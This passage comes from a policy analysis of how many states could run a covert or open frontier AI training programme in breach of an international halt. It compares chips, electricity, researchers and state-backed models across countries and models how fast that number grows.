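*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) finds that American companies operate 48% of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. India is a typical host, where Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all run cloud data centres (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the activities of a country's companies from the activities on its territory. They record nine positions in the AI supply chain for Swiss companies and one for Swiss territory. They warn that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activities is enough on its own to establish government control.

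A host government that decided to break a halt could seize the building that houses American-owned chips and, even without spare parts, keep enough of them running to finish at least one training run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, chips or their memory failed about 200 times in 54 days. If every failure had permanently ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 8% of those chips in a year, or 2% in a 100-day training run.

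Software is the bigger obstacle. Cloud companies manage their servers remotely, and could lock accounts and wipe machines before soldiers reached the control room. The new operators would then have to reinstall system software on thousands of servers. They could probably do this with Nvidia chips, which engineers around the world know how to use. They would have much more trouble with Google's or Amazon's chips, because few people outside those companies have worked on the low-level software.

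A state also could not hide a seizure, because the owner would notice within minutes and tell Washington. Foreign-owned chips are therefore useful to a state willing to break a halt openly, but of little use to a covert programme.

A government can more easily redirect chips quietly if domestic companies own them, but the United States may still have a say over them. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a 2025 deal in which the United States enables the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A government that misused one shipment would expect to lose the next. American companies sell "sovereign AI" packages meant to reduce this kind of dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these packages increase domestic control over computing but often rearrange the dependence instead of removing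 it.

American export rules are a further obstacle for some states. A rule from early 2026 lists Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and a few others as restricted. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that the rule's licence conditions also limit remote use of exported chips by customers from those countries. China still has some access. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 chip there, and Epoch's smuggling study noted that US rules generally let Chinese customers use cloud computing outside China, with some restrictions.

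A count based only on installed chips would leave out Taiwan, which has few large AI data centres but the best access to new chips, because TSMC's factories there make most of the world's AI chips. If the world adds about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it will add more than 80,000 a day on average. A Taiwanese government that seized the output would have enough processors for a 100,000-chip programme in under two days and for a million-chip programme in about two weeks. It would still need servers and networking equipment, which Taiwanese companies also make. Such a seizure seems very unlikely, since Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and the customers would notice at once.

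### Electricity

At the top size level, a million H100s in their servers draw about 1.3 GW. If they run all year:

1.3 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 11,400 GWh, or 11.4 TWh

One million chips would use about 11 TWh, or between 14 and 17 TWh with cooling and other overheads. Before cooling, 100,000 chips would use 1.1 TWh and 10,000 would use 0.11 TWh.

China generates about 10,000 TWh of electricity a year and the United States about 4,400. A site of the largest size would use 0.1% of China's generation and 0.3% of the United States', but about 4% of Britain's, 7% of the United Arab Emirates', 15% of Israel's and 20% of Singapore's. A site at the middle level would use only 2% even in Singapore, and one at the bottom level would use a trivial share in every country that could plausibly want a programme.

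National electricity output is a crude measure of spare power, because most of it already has users. Net exports are one sign of a surplus. France exported about 89 TWh more than it imported in 2024, enough for five or six of the largest sites, including cooling. Germany has been a net importer. Governments can also divert power from existing users. A smelter that produces a million tonnes of aluminium a year uses about 14 TWh, and both Russia and the United Arab Emirates have smelters of roughly that size. Closing one would be expensive, but a government that thought AI would decide its security might well do it.

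Time is often a tighter limit than electricity supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared how long a data centre takes to go from approval to running chips in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at about 22 months, before any delays from the war in Iran, and the United States took about 24. Most countries needed two to three years, and Germany was slowest. In their model of a 100 MW American site, a one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double.

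Cheap electricity gives a country little advantage in producing compute. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compares 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20% between them, because hardware is most of the cost and has a world price. These calculations are commercial, and a state programme need not make a profit. A government can also move its own project to the front of the queue for a grid connection, but it cannot speed up the delivery of transformers or gas turbines.

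Singapore, and probably Israel, could not power 1,000,000 chips without rationing electricity to other users. Singapore refused new data centres for about two years from 2019, partly because of limits on its electricity supply. Taiwan would struggle too. Its state power company stopped approving data centres above 5 MW in the north of the island in 2024. Britain and Germany have enough electricity in total, so they would mainly face delays. For Russia, Canada, France, India, Saudi Arabia and Japan, power is not the main limit at any of the three sizes. Russia is the extreme case, as it generates about 1,200 TWh a year but has very few chips.

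### Researchers

Researchers are harder to count than chips, partly because sources define them differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. If the trend of the last ten years continues, researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a wider count of AI researchers and developers, still puts the United States first. But it also reports that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita.

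Analysts usually identify "top" researchers by their published papers, a method that works better for universities than for companies. The leading laboratories now keep their training methods largely secret, and the people who know those methods are mostly in the United States. China has more top researchers by this count, but it may not lead in the know-how needed for a frontier programme. Its larger count does make a shortage of researchers there very unlikely.

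How many people does a programme need? No laboratory has published a minimum, but the author lists of model reports are a rough guide:

- DeepSeek-R1 has about 200 authors.
- Meta's report on Llama 3 has more than 500.
- Google's report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000.

Google's headcount includes many people who work on products and on serving customers, whom a covert programme could do without. DeepSeek's is closer to what a state would need to build a good model somewhat behind the frontier, where it could still copy published methods.

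A team the size of DeepSeek's needs about 200 people with the right skills. Scher and colleagues guess that there are thousands to tens of thousands of capable researchers worldwide. If there are 10,000, and 31% of them work outside the United States and China, as the Council's figures imply for top researchers, that leaves 3,100 people. Spread evenly over a dozen countries, that would be about 260 per country, enough for one such team in each. In practice they cluster in a few places, and many work for American companies. Google DeepMind, for instance, has its headquarters in London. The British government could ask DeepMind's researchers there to join a state programme, but it could not easily force them to.

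AI that does research reduces the number of researchers a programme needs, though nobody yet knows by how much. If AI systems did half the work of a 200-person team, 100 people could do the rest, and if they did nine-tenths, 20 could. This assumes that those people can do the work the AI can't, which is probably the hardest, such as choosing which experiments are worth a month of computing time. If a government used an American company's best model, the company could cut off access and might be able to tell from the requests what the programme was doing. An open-weight model avoids both problems, but it is usually some months behind the best models, and running it would take up chips that the programme wants for training.

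This makes a shortage of researchers more likely to disappear than a shortage of chips or electricity. Its end would most help a rich state that has chips but no experts, such as Saudi Arabia, and would change little for a country like Israel, which has experts but no chips.

### Fifteen countries compared

The table compares chips, electricity and researchers by country. For countries other than the United States and China, the chip entries are judgements based on the clusters and licences described above, and they include foreign-owned chips. The electricity column gives rounded yearly generation and the share of it that a million H100s would use, not counting cooling. The last column names the main thing each government would lack if it tried to run a 100,000-chip programme without another state's consent.

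| Country | Chips in the country (H100-equivalents) | Electricity (TWh a year) | Researchers | Main shortage at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 36 million | 4,400 (0.3%) | 32% of the top group, most frontier experience | none |
| China | 2–5 million | 10,000 (0.1%) | 37% of the top group | none |
| United Arab Emirates | around 100,000 or more | 170 (7%) | small group, many from abroad | researchers, and chips free of US conditions |
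| Saudi Arabia | tens of thousands | 450 (2.5%) | very few | researchers |
| South Korea | around 100,000 | 620 (2%) | several experienced teams | chips in one place |
| Japan | over 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | several teams | chips in one place |
| Taiwan | tens of thousands, plus factory output | 290 (4%) | strong in hardware, fewer in models | installed chips |
| India | around 100,000 | 2,000 (0.6%) | many engineers, few with frontier experience | domestically owned chips |
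| France | tens of thousands, perhaps 100,000 | 560 (2%) | one leading company, strong universities | chips |
| Britain | tens of thousands, perhaps 100,000 | 285 (4%) | strong, but many work for US companies | domestically owned chips |
| Germany | tens of thousands, perhaps 100,000 | 500 (2%) | strong universities | chips |
| Canada | tens of thousands, perhaps 100,000 | 620 (2%) | strong universities | domestically owned chips |
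| Israel | tens of thousands | 77 (15%) | strong for its size | chips |
| Russia | probably under 10,000 | 1,200 (1%) | some, after heavy emigration since 2022 | chips |
| Singapore | tens of thousands, perhaps 100,000 | 58 (20%) | among the most per person | domestically owned chips |

Chips are the main shortage almost everywhere. The exceptions are the two Gulf states, which can get chips from the United States faster than they can build up a research workforce.

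### How many states are capable now

The number of states depends on which chips count as part of a programme. The low number below includes only states that the public record more or less shows to have enough chips. The middle number, a best estimate, adds states whose own companies and public bodies probably have enough between them. The high number also includes states that would have enough if their governments seized foreign-owned chips or, in Taiwan's case, the output of its factories.

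| Size level (H100-equivalents) | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At a threshold of 10,000 chips, the eight clear cases are the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, India, France, Germany and Switzerland. Switzerland isn't in the table of fifteen, but its public Alps supercomputer has 10,752 chips comparable to H100s, and it has plenty of researchers. The best estimate adds every other country in the table except Russia. Saudi Arabia is the weakest case among these, because a small programme needs fewer chips but nearly as many experts. The high estimate adds Russia, which may have more smuggled or hoarded chips than anyone has documented, and about nine other countries with some AI data centres, such as Norway, the Netherlands, Australia and Malaysia.

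At a threshold of 100,000, the United States and China are certain to be included, and Japan and South Korea are the most likely additions. South Korea would reach the threshold if only about a sixth of the chips that Nvidia promised in 2025 had arrived. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation, so its government would have to pool chips from several companies and link the sites. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, had more than 10,000 chips by mid-2025, and Japan would also have to combine chips from several owners. Either country could fall below the threshold. The high estimate adds France, Germany, Britain, Canada, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. Most of those governments would have to take chips from American companies, which Washington would see, so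 they could hardly cheat in secret.

Only the United States could certainly supply a programme of 1,000,000 chips. Its government would not have to interrupt the leading laboratories because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, others use most AI compute. China has enough chips in total, but a programme of this size would take between a fifth and a half of the country's AI compute and would have to link many sites and mix Huawei chips with Nvidia ones. Cloud customers and AI companies across China would notice. Taiwan is the third state in the high number. No European country has nearly enough chips by itself, and a joint European programme would need more than half of the continent's chips.

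Groups of states also complicate the count at the middle level. The companies and laboratories of France and Germany might together have 100,000 chips, although neither country clearly has that many alone. A halt that bound only the states above that threshold would leave the two free to combine their chips.

Which states a halt most needs to bind depends on its compute limit. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a state with only 10,000 chips could quickly break the halt, so the agreement has to cover about fifteen states, possibly twenty-five. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the most urgent cases are the states with 100,000 chips, of which there are probably about four.

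## What state-backed programmes have built so far

A state with enough chips may still lack the skill to use them. A more direct test is how far the models that governments have already paid for or helped with were behind the best models of their time.

Analysts usually measure that gap in months. They take a model's score on a broad set of tests and count how many months earlier the world's best model first reached the same score. One common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Another is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the best models scored about 60 in the summer of 2026. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so these estimates are more likely to understate the gap than overstate it.

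For training compute, a rule of thumb helps when the developer publishes no total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Falcon 180B had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these models only the "active" parameters count towards the compute estimate.

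### Built from scratch or adapted

Some "national" models are foreign ones with extra training. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates released K2 Think, which started from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. India's Sarvam-M started from a French model, and two early models in Saudi Arabia's ALLaM family started from Meta's Llama 2. In Japan, Rakuten AI 3.0 had support from a government programme but appears to be built on DeepSeek-V3.

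Adapting a model is cheap and can bring a country close to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026. Almost any government can download one. But someone else had to do the expensive training first, and under a halt nobody would publish better models to start from. Therefore, only the models that a state's own teams trained from scratch show whether it could continue alone.

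South Korea's government disqualified Naver, one of the country's biggest technology companies, from a national competition because its entry used Alibaba's components for processing images and sound. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), the government settled the relevant rule only after the companies had submitted their models, and Naver maintained that it could swap in its own components at any time.

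### The United Arab Emirates and South Korea

The United Arab Emirates started early. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. Those older chips had the combined computing power of about 1,300 H100s. The institute placed the model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatGPT had launched with GPT-3.5 ten months earlier, so Falcon was perhaps ten months behind the frontier, or a bit more.

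According to Axios, Falcon later turned towards Arabic and small devices. The more ambitious work moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI's *K2* describes a 70-billion-parameter model that the university built from scratch and that came close to a much larger Chinese model in performance. A reasoning model that no longer depended on Alibaba followed in January 2026, and MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls it the university's first fully sovereign one.

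MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, a set of six models, in September 2026. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. If it trained on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, a normal amount for its size, the run took roughly 1.4 to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MBZUAI (2026) says it built the largest model to compete with the leading open-weight ones. If it can, the Emirates are within a year of the frontier again, though a developer's description of its own product is weak evidence. The university also has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, so some of the skill behind the model is outside the Emirates.

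South Korea offers the best evidence so far that a middle-sized state can get close to the world's best AI models. In June 2025, its science ministry launched a contest to build a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Fifteen groups of companies applied and the ministry chose five, planning to eliminate some every six months and give their resources to the rest. For the first round, it rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents for three of the teams and spent some $45 million on data. The whole budget was about $350 million.

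The strongest entry came from Motif Technologies, a little-known company that joined late and has fewer than 30 staff and 768 Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 1,750 H100s. It trained its Motif 3 model from scratch. Kan and colleagues estimated that the compute, including experiments, cost about $15 million in total, and considered Motif 3 the best open model outside China when it came out.

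Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Among the three other teams, Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the leading American models scored 61 to 63 in August, and that the ministry estimated that meeting the 95% target required a score above 57.

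Motif 3, released in July, is probably some six to nine months behind the frontier, since its score of 47 was probably the best available around the turn of the year. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) says that before June only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model at 51 or above, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was about level with the best in February 2026, must have scored 50 or less. The other three Korean models are probably a year or more behind. *GPU support for three national AI teams* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the ministry asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the tests, and that Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation.

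The ministry then eliminated Motif, which had ranked last with both the users and the expert judges, whose criteria included "future plans". Whether or not that decision was right, a state that can build a good model may still fail to pick the right people to build it.

South Korea is now trying again with more money. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, most of it in 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Each chip does about eight times the 8-bit work of an H100, so together they equal around 80,000 H100s, close to the middle size level. Companies have to match the public money. The programme is due to start in March 2027, a month after the old contest picks its two finalists. It is unclear how the two will fit together (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).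 Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, told Ahn (2026, *Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung on frontier AI*) that competing as an equal with American companies would be unrealistic. He is aiming for a model almost as good as the best Chinese ones.

### Europe, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Russia

**France** has a strong private company, Mistral, more than a national programme. The French state's investment bank owns a small stake in Mistral, and the armed forces use its models. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 134.1 for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Mistral trained its next large model, Mistral Large 3, from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips and released it in December 2025. France may have lost ground since then. All six laboratories above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in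 July 2026 were American or Chinese, and Kan and colleagues ranked Motif ahead of every open model from outside China, including Mistral's.

In **Switzerland**, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on up to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer. They published everything about it in September 2025, including the training compute of 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It was about as capable as a mid-sized Llama model from July 2024, and so roughly as capable as the first GPT-4 from March 2023. But the team had aims other than catching up with OpenAI. It excluded data that website owners had asked AI developers not to use, and it covered more than a thousand languages.

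**India's** government lent the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100 chips through its AI Mission. Sarvam had adapted its earlier model, Sarvam-M, from an existing one, but in February 2026 it released a 105-billion-parameter model of its own. The new model has about 10 billion active parameters, and training it on 12 trillion tokens took around 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Sarvam compared it favourably with DeepSeek-R1, which was then 13 months old.

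**Japan's** economy ministry has subsidised compute for model developers since 2024. That December, a public research institute finished training a 172-billion-parameter model from scratch, using about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The institute reported that the model beat GPT-3.5, which was then two years old. The government has since planned about a trillion yen of support over five years for a much larger domestic model.

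**Saudi Arabia** has the widest gap between its AI funding and the models it has built. Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, runs a chatbot mainly for Arabic speakers on the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model. It has been more active in buying chips and investing, and put $3 billion into Elon Musk's AI company in early 2026.

**Russia** did better than its chip supply would suggest. Sber, a majority state-owned bank, released a preview of GigaChat Ultra in November 2025. The model has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active. Sber says it trained the model from scratch, and presented it as a rival to DeepSeek-V3 from earlier that year. If Sber used 10 trillion training tokens, the training would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The design closely resembles DeepSeek's published one, which would have saved Sber many experiments.

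The table lists one or two from-scratch models for each country. The gaps are estimates based on the comparisons above, and the estimate for Saudi Arabia is little more than a guess.

| Country | Model and date | Chips for training (H100-equivalents) | Training FLOP | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B, September 2023 | about 1,300 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 10 or more |
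| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon, September 2026 | not public | 1–3 × 10²⁴ | perhaps under 12 |
| South Korea | Motif 3, July 2026 | about 1,750 | about 10²⁵ at most | 6–9 |
| France | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | about 3,000 | over 10²⁴ | around 12 |
| Switzerland | Apertus, September 2025 | about 4,100 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 30 |
| India | Sarvam 105B, February 2026 | up to 4,100 | 7 × 10²³ | 13 or more |
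| Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | hundreds | 2 × 10²⁴ | about 24 |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 34B, August 2025 | not public | not public | well over 12 |
| Russia | GigaChat Ultra, November 2025 | not public | about 2 × 10²⁴ | 12 or more |

None of the known clusters in the table reached 10,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest of the three size levels, but smaller clusters can still exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Motif's chips could pass that limit in about ten days. Six of the seven countries other than Saudi Arabia have probably passed it already. With the United States and China, that makes eight states that have probably done what such a halt would forbid. Russia is one of the eight, although it probably has too few chips to count as capable at the 10,000 level. The best estimate of fifteen states is therefore too low for a limit this strict.

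### The United States

The American government does not appear to be training its own frontier model, and has had little reason to, since it can buy the world's best from companies under its jurisdiction. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI had already agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the nuclear weapons laboratories to use.

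The largest civilian programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to train AI models on them for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biology. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Twenty-four organisations, including the leading AI developers, signed agreements to take part. A model for designing alloys is very different from a general model that could replace AI researchers, but the programme gives a government department the machines and staff it would need to build a general one.

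El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, has 44,544 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, and is used mainly for secret work on nuclear weapons. At the rate used for the size levels, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours, though it would probably be slower because it was designed for physics. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a much bigger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These are equivalent to well over 200,000 H100s, so a single national laboratory would exceed the middle size level without help from a cloud company.

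The US government could use the Defense Production Act to get more computing power. The Act lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An order for 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 0.3% of the country's total. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude.

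The government's power to compel companies has limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. No court has decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to make a company train a model against its will, and engineers can resign. But the government could rent chips in large numbers without compelling anyone, and cost would not be much of an obstacle when it spends more than $800 billion a year on defence.

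### China

China has a close second place. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than fourteen. Other measures for 2026 differ widely:

- Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as saying that the gap "has effectively closed", since the top American model led by only 2.7% in March.
- Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July. The first American model to score that much had come out only 37 days before.
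- CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring.
- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest leading models at hacking tasks.

The general tests, which everyone can practise for, give the smallest gaps. A government agency has an interest in finding its own country ahead, but the British institute took part in the cyber tests and reached the same result. Four to nine months is a fair summary of the gap, though the upper end may be nearer the truth by now. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as the possible gap, and mentions export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one).

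Private companies built these Chinese models, and much of the state's direct support is quite small and comes from cities. According to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), Shanghai pays 10% of the rent when a company trains a large model on computers in the city, and Hangzhou sets aside 50 million yuan (about $6.8 million) a year for smaller firms to buy compute. Hangzhou's yearly fund is less than half of what Motif 3 cost.

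The state does more in data centres. Strider, a private intelligence firm, and SCSP, an American think tank, identified 207 AI data centres with Chinese owners, about half of them in operation by early 2025. They found that 184 of these had a combined planned or existing capacity of 750 exaFLOPS (7.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second), equal to about 750,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations. The central government had asked for only 105 exaFLOPS of AI compute by 2025, and has steered new sites towards the west, where electricity is plentiful. At least 88 of the 856 organisations involved had links to the army, the defence industry or groups under US sanctions, though a link can be as minor as a supply contract. Strider and SCSP also both depend on concern about China for their income. Still, a Chinese ministry that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents could start with existing data centres.

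China's leading developers are private but not independent of the state. Z.ai is typical. Researchers from Tsinghua, a state university, founded it in 2019, and funds belonging to several city governments invested in it. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion by July, according to CAISI. With so much private money available, the city funds matter less for its budget than for its relations with officials. The state also holds 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and these stakes carry unusual rights, such as a board seat. A 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property in wartime or an emergency.

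China's state-owned companies have also trained large models, with less success. China Telecom's TeleChat2, from 2024, was trained on Chinese chips with about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3 a few months later, but it never ranked among the leading models. In both countries, private companies lead, and the state's strength is its ability to direct them.

Specialists disagree about whether Beijing will use that ability. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures for the first Chinese model that is dangerously good at hacking: the developer publishes it, the state gives trusted organisations access first, or the state keeps it secret and ties the developer to itself. Of the four ChinaTalk staff members who gave odds on secrecy, three put it at 10 to 20%, partly because Xi Jinping has seen that state control doesn't produce breakthroughs. The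 fourth, Irene Zhang, thought it the most likely outcome, at 45%, and argued that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. The difficulty would be the people, because China's best AI researchers are few and know one another. Zhang therefore thinks officials are more likely to absorb part of an existing company than to build a secret laboratory.

### How many states have come within a year

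The United States and China have clearly built models within a year of the frontier, and they do so continuously. South Korea probably did so in July 2026 with Motif 3. France did in 2025 if Mistral Medium 3 counts, and the Emirates did in 2023 on a generous reading of Falcon 180B, and perhaps again with K2 Horizon. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk about the Artificial Analysis index, names the same three countries after the two leaders. That makes two clear cases, three on the best recent evidence, and five if every doubtful case is included.

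The British government has no model of its own near the frontier. Epoch AI lists some of Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but an American company owns them.

Other ways of counting also put the United States and China far ahead. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and five to third-placed South Korea. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts data in which the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. Many more countries appear at a much lower compute threshold. Our World in Data's dataset of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which costs at least a few hundred thousand dollars, includes models from Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Ukraine.

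The Korean result poses the biggest problem for a halt between the United States and China alone. Scher and colleagues allowed a couple of years for the next developer to catch up. If a company with 30 people was six to nine months behind in the summer of 2026, that estimate looks too long, at least for reaching the level at which the leaders stopped.

### Why a poor result proves little

Most of these governments weren't trying very hard. The first round of the Korean contest used about 3% of the chips in the country, and India lent Sarvam roughly a tenth of the chips in its subsidy scheme. Several programmes were mainly meant to produce a model that handled the country's own languages well, or one that hospitals and ministries could use without sending data abroad. A government content with such a model doesn't need to try to match the frontier models, particularly when it can rent Claude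 or download Kimi.

A frightened government could do a lot more. If South Korea took all of its roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents for a single programme, it would have 57 times what Motif had, a difference equal to about two and a half years of growth in frontier training compute. It could also have the engineers of Motif, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Naver work together instead of competing as they did in the contest. The programme would still face delays, because a team that has only used a few thousand chips has to learn how to keep 100,000 working together. Even so, the public models are better read as a minimum than a maximum for what a state can do.

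Indexes also can't rule out unannounced programmes, because a secret model wouldn't appear on them. A secret team can't learn from millions of users, but that matters less if it starts with a good open-weight model.

The record overstates what these teams could have done alone, because all of them were following a leader that kept advancing. They could copy published methods and train on text written by better models, and they knew in advance that what they were attempting was possible. DeepSeek's published design alone seems to have helped developers in at least two other countries. A state that broke a halt would have this help only until it matched the last models made before the halt. After that, it would have to advance without help, and so far only American companies have shown that they can lead at the frontier for long.

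## How fast the number of capable states grows

The teams behind these models were all trying to keep up with a moving frontier. A halt would stop that movement, so a state that wanted to cheat would only have to reach a fixed level, and it could take as many years as it could stay hidden. The number of states that can reach a fixed level may rise while the number that can keep up with a moving frontier falls, though people often treat the two tasks as the same.

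A country can fall further behind the frontier and still become able to train a model at today's frontier level. For example, a country might start with a tenth of the compute needed for a frontier training run and double its compute every year. Frontier runs grow about fivefold a year, so after one year the country has only a twenty-fifth of what a new frontier run takes. But if better training methods have cut the compute needed to match the original run to a third, the country has 60% of what it needs to match that run, and a few months later it has enough.

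Keeping up is also getting more expensive. Frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The compute for South Korea's Motif 3 cost about $15 million. Five years from now, the same fraction of frontier spending would be nearly $8 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. The public money for South Korea's next programme, about $3.5 billion, would cover roughly a month of Anthropic's spending at the 2026 rate. At most three states are clearly within a year of the frontier now, and the number could easily fall to two.

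Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control the world's AI chips. The post treats other countries' consent as optional because none of them can do much with AI. That is roughly right for the moving frontier. But the post also warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding the machines. The two governments therefore have to achieve what they want "before a few decades are up", by which time the other countries would matter a great deal.

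*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though most chips are in American data centres. A country needs a large share of the world's chips to keep up with the frontier, but to reach a fixed level of capability it only needs enough chips, whatever its share.

### How long a smaller state has to wait

Suppose that a state has a share *s* of the compute needed for some fixed capability, and that the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement is 1/*g*ᵗ of its original size. The state qualifies when that fraction has fallen to *s*, which happens after

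*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a state with a tenth of the compute:

- if *g* is 3, the wait is ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years
- if *g* is 1.5, the wait is ln(10) / ln(1.5) ≈ 5.7 years

A state with a hundredth of the compute waits 4.2 or 11.4 years, only twice as long as a state with a tenth, because each tenfold shortage adds the same number of years.

The higher rate is a common estimate for today's research. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) both assume the lower rate, 1.5, for a strict halt. Rahman chose it after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty is meant to stop algorithmic progress but would more realistically slow it. The figure is an informed guess that nobody has measured, since no government has tried such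 a halt.

### How fast the requirement falls today

The figure of 3 has better evidence, but it may be too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly factor at roughly 2 to 6. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and leaves out gains from later stages, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers.

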